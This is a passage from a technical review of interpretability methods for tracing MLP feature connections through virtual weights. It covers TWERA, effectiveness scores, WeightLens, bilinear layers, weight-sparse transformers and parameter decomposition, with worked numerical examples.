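Weak activations often have mixed meanings, so the target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

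TWERA_ij = E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j] × V_ij

Suppose a target feature is active at strength 0.1 on ten tokens where source X is active at strength 1, and at strength 5 on one token where source Y is active at strength 1. If both sources have a virtual weight of 1 to the target, X's ERA is ten times Y's, but X's TWERA is 0.17 and Y's is 0.83.

Sorting by TWERA made the game feature's list of connections much easier to interpret. It kept the sensible connections from the original list, such as one to a feature for the sport of ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated ones. But the method fails in predictable ways. In the next example, the target has the same strength whenever it is active, so TWERA is the virtual weight times the source's average activation on the tokens where the target is active.

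| Source | Virtual weight | Average activation when the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the target | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Always active with the target | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Inhibitor that always switches the target off | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger present in 1 of 10,000 activations, at strength 5 | 0.7 | 0.0005 | 0.00035 |

TWERA correctly gives 0 to the first source, but it also gives 0 to the inhibitor, even though the inhibitor is what keeps the target off on some inputs. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition poorly. They also report that many extremely small virtual weights get a high TWERA, so the statistic makes some weak connections look important as well as removing large irrelevant ones.

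TWERA is still better grounded than the regression discussed earlier, because a source with a virtual weight of zero scores zero however well it predicts the target. But TWERA depends on the dataset as well as the weights. A trigger that never appears in the dataset scores zero, and a different dataset would produce a different ranking.

Data can also be used only to choose which features to include, without changing the strength of any connection. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 two-number addition prompts through Claude 3.5 Haiku, kept only the features active on at least ten of them, and looked at the raw virtual weights between those features. Most connections now made sense, including those from features for particular numbers to the lookup-table features described earlier. This seems a good option when the MLP feature belongs to a narrow task, though it would miss causes from outside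 the task.

### A one-layer model with every connection written out

Toy models don't show whether interference harms a trained language model. For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The model has no normalization, so every path through the stream is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

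The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and the context has 1,024 positions, for a total of 5,120 possible inputs. The attention layer has four heads, each with its own weights.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position, through attention, to logit | 83.9 million |
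| Token or position, through attention, to feature | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine attention | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. With the transcoder's error added back, this expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes correctly by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to a logit is the one to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. Embeddings and logits don't depend on a dictionary, so an imperfect dictionary can't have caused this interference.

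### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, between the outputs with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists the weight's contributions to all the logits, and Var_p is the variance when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability p. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, this becomes

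½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

A large weight can have almost no effect because of the factor p_j(1 − p_j). Suppose the source is a token that appears at 1% of positions, with s = 1. A weight of 3 to a candidate with a probability of 0.0001 at those positions has an effectiveness of about 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a candidate with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.001, more than 200 times as much.

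Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when the weight is removed. A positive value means that the weight improves predictions. For a weight to the logit of token j, the change at one position is

log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw (the last term only if j is the correct token)

With s = w = 1 and p_j = 0.3, removing the weight changes the loss by −0.21 when another token is correct and by +0.79 when j is correct, so the weight helps if j is correct more than 21% of the time. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", its positive weight can only increase the loss there.

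When Turner, Wu and Batson sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" fell to about three orders of magnitude below the top, and "E" rose to second place behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The highest-ranked tokens were all plausible upper-case continuations.

Raw weights are sometimes informative. For a feature active on Chinese text, the largest weights already went to a Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Sorting by effectiveness doesn't always separate helpful weights from harmful ones. A feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest raw weights to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved those down but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones near the top.

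### What activates a newline feature

For example, one transcoder feature is strongly active only on line breaks, and its strongest examples are in repeated declarations in programming languages such as Java. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the context. The line-break token has only a weak positive weight, and certain whitespace tokens have the most negative weights. One would guess from these weights that the feature depends on position.

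But position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel: when one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99. Their sum never exceeds about 30% of the input required to activate the feature. The rest comes through attention to tokens typical of code, such as "public". Attention supplies similar amounts on line breaks and other whitespace, so the negative weights keep the feature off on other whitespace.

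Those negative weights and the line-break weight ranked highest by effectiveness. Effectiveness can detect inhibition because it is calculated by removing a weight's contribution to a feature's pre-activation and applying the activation function again. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 0 has a pre-activation of −0.2, which includes −1 from an inhibitor. Without the inhibitor, the pre-activation would be 0.8 and the feature would be on. TWERA does not count this inhibition because the feature is off on the original input.

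The score also includes how much the resulting change in the feature affects the next-token prediction. Someone who only wants to know what computes the feature could leave out that part and rank the inputs by how much they change its activation.

### How many weights the model needs

Turner, Wu and Batson measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six groups to compare it with effectiveness across the whole model. Weights with low effectiveness barely affected the loss, and those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights in the sample were all helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

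They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss in nats on new text. An increase of 0.01 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%.

| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, and uniform guessing would give 8.32. Removing the smallest weights instead hurt performance far more in nearly every case. With only 1% of the weights kept, roughly as many as the original model has, performance was much worse.

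A large share of the virtual weights can be removed, but removing 85% still leaves 17 times as many as there are original parameters. A better score might not reduce that number much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Tens of percent were still helpful after the researchers excluded those whose confidence interval included zero.

These counts treat every helpful weight as equally important. In the sample, the total contribution of the helpful weights was about 13 times that of the harmful ones, and most of it came from a few weights. Keeping an estimated 2.4% of all weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. But 2.4% is about 8 million weights, and the estimate assumes that the effects of removing individual weights add up.

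That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Suppose an output should be 1 and already gets 1 from elsewhere, and two features that are always active together add 0.5 and −0.5. Removing either weight alone makes the output wrong, so both count as helpful, but removing both changes nothing. The positional inputs to the newline feature nearly cancel in this way. Some of the 47.6% may therefore be weights that could be removed in groups without making the model worse.

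Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that the main problem is the choice of units, or basis. A model can look dense in one basis and sparse in another. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words, 2,000 begin them, and the model has learned that any of the first group can precede any of the second. Connecting every pair of tokens directly takes 2 million weights, while connecting them through one unit for "a word has just ended" takes 3,000. They suggest that grouping tokens by language or part of speech might simplify the model in the same way, and note that some of their transcoder features still have several meanings.

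This is plausible, but they haven't found such a basis. Much of what a small language model learns may be many weak statistical preferences with no shorter description. Their model was also still improving when training ended, so a fully trained one might have a different mix of helpful and harmful weights. Someone studying one MLP feature can therefore treat large virtual weights as candidates to test, but can't safely ignore small ones.

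### Describing features from weights

Other researchers have obtained useful descriptions from weights despite the interference, mostly by aiming for less than a complete circuit. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared SAE features directly with the vocabulary. The dot products of a feature's encoder with the token embeddings indicate which tokens might activate the feature. The dot products of its decoder with the unembedding (the matrix that produces the logits) indicate which tokens it promotes.

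Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. Judged by the tokens they promote, an average of 24% of features per layer counted as semantic in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These shares depend on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set the threshold for each criterion at the median of one layer, so half of the features at that layer pass each test.

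In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers had coherent output tokens, but over half did in the last layer. Coherent input tokens were common in the early layers and almost disappeared after the first third of the model. Comparing a later feature with token embeddings can therefore only partly show what causes it, because attention and MLPs have added much of what the feature responds to.

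A language model judged the token lists without knowing the labels and largely agreed with them, with a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Liu and Deng also removed semantic features on real prompts and measured how much the logit of each feature's top token changed. In 88–100% of pairs, the change was larger than when they removed a non-semantic feature of matched size. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones.

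Part of this effect follows from how they chose the token, since the decoder points towards that token's logit. A change in a logit also doesn't show that the connection is useful, because removing the weight from "IN" to "utions" would lower a logit too. The coherent lists are better evidence against interference, which would rarely produce ten forms of the same word. The removal test doesn't cover the encoder side, as Liu and Deng point out, so it gives no direct evidence about what activates a feature.

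Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, do test the input side. Their method, WeightLens, describes transcoder features by the tokens that activate them:

1. Compute the dot product of the feature's encoder with every token embedding, and keep tokens that are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model.
2. Compute its dot products with the decoders of all features in earlier layers, keep those beyond 3 standard deviations, and add the tokens that describe them.
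3. Run the model on each candidate token, and keep only those that activate the feature.

The third step is necessary because the thresholds let some interference through. If the weights were normally distributed, a cutoff of 4 would admit one or two of GPT-2's 50,000 tokens by chance, and a cutoff of 3 would admit about 33 of the 24,576 features in each earlier layer. Running the model removes false candidates without a dataset, so the method can in principle find triggers that no text sample contains. The method can't recover a working connection of ordinary size, because the thresholds exclude it.

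This procedure produced descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In an automated evaluation on Gemma, its descriptions were generally clearer than those based on strongly activating text, and at least as good at predicting what would activate the feature. The text-based descriptions covered more of what a feature responds to, probably because many features also depend on context.

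WeightLens can't describe features that need a particular context, because it requires a token that activates the feature by itself. It did worst in layer 12 of Gemma, where only about six features are active per token and most respond to very specific contexts. Descriptions from text were also poor for the features WeightLens couldn't describe, so the difficulty doesn't come only from reading weights. WeightLens takes little compute, so it is a good method to try first on an MLP feature that responds to a word, but it will probably find nothing for one that computes a conjunction across a sentence.

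### Learning which weights to keep together

None of these methods tests whether a whole set of connections works together. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does this by learning a score for each weight and ranking the weights by score. At every training step, the method draws a random number k and turns the scores into multipliers between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It applies the multipliers to the weights, measures the loss, and adjusts the scores to reduce it. Because k keeps changing, the final ranking has to work for small sets as well as large ones. The method is named after Russian dolls because the smaller sets are nested inside the larger ones.

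They tested their ranking on the toy model with 128 features, 16 dimensions and a known matrix A. To reproduce the original results reliably, they fixed W_down at random values and trained only the other parameters. They then compared their ranking with raw weight size, ERA, TWERA, how often each pair of features was active together, and expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples points along the path at random.

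Expected gradients and Matryoshka attribution were both much better at identifying the real connections than the other methods, including TWERA and raw weight size. The methods differed more clearly when Arora and colleagues kept only the k highest-ranked weights, set the rest to zero, and measured the loss. One version of Matryoshka attribution gave the best results. At some sizes, removing interference gave the reduced network a lower loss than the full one, as the second definition predicts.

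This is strong evidence that the ranking works in the toy model, which has only 16,384 virtual weights and whose correct connections are known. The one-layer language model has 20,000 times as many, and a dictionary of 10 million features would have 100 trillion pairs. The method also learns from the loss on data, so a connection that matters only for an input outside the data gets no useful score.

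## Using neurons, bilinear layers or sparse weights instead

A ranking of virtual weights is only as good as the dictionary features at either end. The alternatives are to use different units or to train a network whose weights are easier to interpret. Using neurons takes the least work because they need no dictionary.

### Neurons as units

Because φ acts on each neuron separately, a residual feature's contribution to a neuron's pre-activation can be computed exactly for a given normalization factor. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so using them avoids a transcoder's approximation.

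Each neuron's contribution to an MLP feature's pre-activation can also be computed exactly, so one can trace the feature to neurons and each neuron to residual features. This is practical if a few neurons account for most of the pre-activation. If hundreds do, one has to account for each neuron's threshold, and the problem is as hard as before.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few neurons can account for a whole behaviour. They used Marks and colleagues' subject-verb agreement task on Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked units by integrated gradients on 300 sentence pairs, set all but the top-ranked units to their averages, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs.

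Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work compared learned features with the output coordinates, which would have exaggerated the advantage of features. Their explanation is that φ gives each neuron a special status, which the output coordinates lack, and this makes the network more likely to align what it represents with single neurons.

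Circuits made of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits made of neurons. The difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, the method based on layer-wise relevance propagation. Circuits of about 200 neurons then had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and computing the scores took one backward pass instead of ten.

RelP changes the model's derivatives but not its outputs. It treats attention weights and normalization denominators as constants. It also writes Swish as z × σ(z), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and treats σ(z) as a constant. At z = 2, Swish returns 1.76 and its true slope is 1.09, so activation times gradient gives 2.18. RelP instead uses σ(2) = 0.88 as the slope, which gives 1.76, matching the output. Where a gated neuron multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the gradient to each, because otherwise each would be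 credited with the whole product. If the input to Swish and the number it is multiplied by are both 2, the neuron outputs 3.52 and each is credited with 1.76.

The scores therefore add up correctly, but only for one input. The factor σ(z) = φ(z)/z, which is the modifier in Sharkey's analysis, depends on every active feature. RelP holds it constant at its value from the current run, so the scores don't explain why the gate was open.

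The connections between neurons are also much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges on one example. To reach a faithfulness above 80%, they needed about 100,000 edges, which is too many for anyone to read.

Smaller pieces of a circuit can be readable. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons in the chat version of the model were identified as important. Of these, 23 were chosen for their especially meaningful automatic descriptions and fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This shows that some neurons have a clear role, but it gives little evidence about the other 234.

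### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP without the nonlinearity. It computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) and multiplies the result by an output matrix, so neuron k outputs (w_k · x)(v_k · x), where w_k and v_k are rows of W and V. If we write x as a sum of residual features, leaving out the dictionary's error, the pre-activation of MLP feature j is

β_j + Σ_i Σ_m c_i c_m B_im

B_im = Σ_k E_jk (w_k · f_i)(v_k · f_m)

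For a feature of the MLP's output, we replace E with E W_out. The matrix B depends only on weights and feature directions, so it is the same on every input. Since c_i c_m equals c_m c_i, we can replace both B_im and B_mi with their average without changing the result. The remaining nonlinearity is the dictionary's ReLU.

In Sharkey's terms, the modifier m(x) is now Wx, a linear function of the residual features, so the circularity disappears.

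For AND, let W read feature a and V read feature b, both with weight 1. The neuron outputs ab.

| Input | ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | ab |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a = 2, b = 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The interaction matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in both off-diagonal entries, so neither feature has any effect alone, however strong it is. With ReLU, we needed the bias and the range of each coefficient to conclude even that neither feature was sufficient at ordinary strengths. But the product has no threshold, so two weak features still produce a weak output.

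OR is harder, because a + b − ab contains terms with only one feature, and a bilinear layer without biases can produce only products. Feature a acting alone has to go through a², which quadruples when a doubles. Biases p and q supply the missing terms:

(Wx + p) ⊙ (Vx + q) = Wx ⊙ Vx + q ⊙ Wx + p ⊙ Vx + p ⊙ q

One neuron can then compute (1 − a)(1 − b), and subtracting that from 1 gives OR. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues report in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that training often doesn't use this flexibility. They left biases out of most of their models because doing so didn't hurt performance.

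A table of pairs is large, but one can summarize it. Let Q be the symmetric matrix for one MLP feature in the coordinates of the residual stream. Its eigenvectors u_r and eigenvalues λ_r give

xᵀQx = λ₁(u₁ · x)² + λ₂(u₂ · x)² + …

so a few large eigenvalues would mean that a few directions determine the feature. The AND has two, ½ and −½, which correspond to

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

When b is 0, the two squares cancel. When a and b are equal, only the first remains.

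Interference remains a problem. In a 512-dimensional stream, Q has 131,328 independent entries, but 16,384 residual features form 134 million pairs, counting each feature with itself. There are about 1,000 pairs for each independent entry, so many of the pair values must be side effects of overlapping directions.

The description also gets more complicated with depth. Sharkey expands a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP into products of two paths, where each path is either the direct one from the embedding or one through an attention head. With four heads, there are 25 ordered pairs. If we ignore attention and normalization, each further bilinear layer can double the number of factors in the largest product, so a stack of 12 could contain products of 4,096 factors. We can realistically read one layer at a time, but not the whole network as one formula.

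### What bilinear models have shown so far

Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters on simple stories and then trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs. They highlight one MLP feature, which they say they cherry-picked. It is active on negations such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good".

The MLP feature's strongest interactions resemble an AND. Residual features that promote negative words interact strongly with features for negation, but neither kind interacts much with itself. The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the toy AND. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, while adding a negation feature strongly activates the positive one. An approximation using these two eigenvectors correlates with the MLP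 feature's true activation at 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active.

Across this model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters, the best single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. That is surprisingly good for so few directions, but a correlation of 0.75 explains only 56% of the variance. The figures also exclude inputs on which the feature is off, where correlations are generally lower, so they aren't evidence that a few eigenvectors can predict when the feature switches on.

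These results depend heavily on the dictionary. When Pearce and colleagues trained one SAE 16 times as long, its average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although its normalized reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. A feature can therefore look very complicated because its SAE needed more training.

They also tested the method on an image task with a known answer, which was to detect whether a handwritten digit resembled either a particular image or its negative. A single eigenvector, computed from the weights alone, was enough to do the task. This is impressive, but the task suits a bilinear layer unusually well, because (u · x)² is large for inputs that match either u or −u. They also had to train a bilinear network for this, since the method doesn't work on the original network.

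Using bilinear layers reduces accuracy only slightly in the models compared, which had about 30 million parameters and were trained on the same simple stories. ReGLU is a gated layer with ReLU in the gate.

| Final loss | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% fewer passes through the data, but each pass took longer, so it had no advantage at equal training time. A better implementation of either layer could change this result.

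*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) says that deployed models still use gated layers, so getting a bilinear model requires training from scratch. This overstates the obstacle, since Pearce and colleagues had already converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They used a version of Swish with an adjustable parameter β, z/(1 + e^(−βz)), which is the usual Swish at β = 1 and the linear function z/2 at β = 0. They lowered β to 0 over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy that had the same extra training at the original β, which means about 5% higher perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking.

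Conversion makes the layer readable, but the interaction matrices describe the converted model. The extra training may have changed how the model computes a feature, so one would have to check any circuit against the original model.

### Transformers with sparse weights

One can also keep φ and remove most of the weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also kept only a quarter of the activations at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes.

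Sparse weights help with the nonlinearity because each neuron has few inputs. If a neuron reads three channels (single coordinates of the residual stream), one can tabulate its response to every combination of ten values per channel with 1,000 evaluations. With 512 inputs, the same table would have 10⁵¹² entries. Sparse weights also rule out most interference weights because few connections remain. Gao calls this the big advantage of the approach in a forum comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

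For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task well. A node in these circuits is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight. They learned which nodes to keep by minimizing task loss and circuit size together, and they fixed every other node at its mean activation over the training data. At equal task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

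The clearest circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP is positive on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron. These two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges, so someone tracing them without knowing the task would have to consider only 32 irrelevant edges.

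Other circuits are messier. One determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and further parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217 edges. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task.

However, they used the circuit to predict errors. Because the circuit takes an average, unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested, and a very long list should dilute the signal until a nested list looks flat. Both errors occurred. The second also occurred in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. Correct predictions about new inputs are better evidence for a circuit than a low task loss.

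Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making the weights sparser at a fixed total size makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes circuits smaller and predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

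To learn about an existing dense model, they train a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before each attention layer and each MLP. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar edit for predicting a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and they are better evidence that the two models share usable directions than that they share a circuit.

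### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

The announcement of this work, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describes the circuits as global and not dependent on a particular input. The weights are the same on every input, but the pruning uses data from one narrow task. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes of the quotation circuit on all their training data, only some kept a single meaning. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* addresses this problem by testing whether individual weights are understandable over the full training distribution.

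Drori raises a more basic objection in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. He replicates the main results and presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't match the model's "true computations".

The AND neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1.5), shows how pruning could cause this. Suppose its inputs are 0 or 1, and b is 1 on 80% of the training text. Pruning b by fixing it at its mean of 0.8 turns the neuron into ReLU(a − 0.7), which is 0.3 whenever a is 1. The pruned neuron therefore responds to a alone, although it needed both inputs in the full model. If a is enough for the narrow task, the search will keep this version, because it optimizes for task loss and not for how the full model works.

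Gao and colleagues also showed that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely harms performance on the task. This rules out circuits the model doesn't use at all. But the AND neuron would pass this test too, since the full model may need it for a different reason than the pruned model does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require a stricter test. Drori's objection applies less to the long-list prediction because that prediction held in the unpruned model.

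### Sparse connections between dictionary features

Drori has also tried to get sparse connections without retraining the model. His *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* learn a mask of zeros and ones for the virtual weights between dictionary features, so a later feature's pre-activation is a sum over the few earlier features that the mask keeps. The mask is the same on every input, whereas Jacobian sparse autoencoders penalize slopes, which vary from input to input. The mask can keep negative weights, so the method can include inhibitors that TWERA misses.

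On Pythia-70M, reconstruction improved as Drori allowed more connections, and many of the connections made sense. But one feature, active on capitalized words after "of", kept 169 inputs. Most of these inputs seemed to be active on "of" in different contexts, so the dictionary had split one useful direction into many narrow ones. Drori expects clear benefits only below about 20 connections per feature, and doubts that his examples show more than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs would.

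Many features never activated, which also happened with ordinary dictionaries trained with the same code. The method also takes attention patterns from the original model, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* warns that cross-layer transcoders can skip steps of a computation. The experiment is too preliminary to be evidence for or against sparse connections in general.

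### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition aims to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used attributions to estimate which components mattered. Each component had as many parameters as the whole network, so splitting a 67-million-parameter model into 100 components would take 6.7 billion parameters.

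Stochastic parameter decomposition reduces this cost by splitting each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Subcomponent c maps an input x to (v_c · x) u_c, and Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. For a subcomponent of the MLP's input matrix, v_c · f_i is its response to residual feature i, and u_c determines how much that response adds to each neuron's pre-activation.

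For every token, a small extra network predicts each subcomponent's importance g_c, a number between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g_c and 1 and penalizes any change in the model's output. A subcomponent is therefore left unchanged when g_c is 1 and can be scaled by any factor from 0 to 1 when g_c is 0. A second penalty keeps the importances low.

The method removes many random combinations of subcomponents, so it has to count two subcomponents as important if their effects cancel, even though removing both would change nothing.

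*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging removals among the supposedly unimportant parts. It applies this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, and an average of 205 were important for each token.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Share of training at which the original model had this loss |
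|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents therefore gives a model about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. The researchers also searched for harmful removals, and the divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how well the method scales and what its components mean. Complete robustness may be an unreasonable requirement, because an adversary can combine thousands of tiny effects that would never coincide in practice, but the decomposition clearly leaves out parts that can matter.

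When each method used its usual training objective, the subcomponents preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders at the same sparsity. That comparison favours the subcomponents, because their training uses the model's final output while transcoders learn to match each layer's output. This advantage disappeared when both methods used the same objective, although the subcomponents did better when the evaluation differed from the training objective. As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited subcomponents by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

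Someone tracing an MLP feature still has to account for the nonlinearity φ. Several subcomponents of the input matrix can feed the same neuron, and their effects after φ aren't separable. The benefit is a shorter list of candidates, chosen by tests that include φ.

The newest version gives up part of the original aim to reach larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) train the weight components jointly with a sparse dictionary on the residual stream, and dictionary feature c switches component c on or off. They train the active components to reproduce the output of a single weight matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the model. A transcoder is a special case of their framework. In the general version, one direction can determine when a component is active and another how strongly it contributes.

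The new method was tested on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. To measure interpretability, a language model was given four examples on which a component is active and one from another component, and had to pick the odd one out. In Gemma-2-2B, it was right 62% of the time for the new method's components and 20% for the adversarial method's, the rate expected from guessing, so the adversarial method evidently didn't work in that setting. But the new method drops the requirements that components add up to the original weights and survive arbitrary removals, after tests in which those requirements had mixed or negative effects. It therefore explains what a matrix does on the training data more than what the matrix contains.

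To connect component 1 to a later component 2, Cao and colleagues use the score

E[g₂ g₁ (v₁ · x)] × (u₁ · v₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are 1 when the components are active and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as the expected residual attribution for transcoders, so it also gives a low score to rare triggers and to inhibitors that switch their target off. They therefore check selected connections by intervening on the weights. Between the two matrices of a single MLP, the factor u₁ · v₂ would leave out φ, and the score would have the same problem as the naive product.
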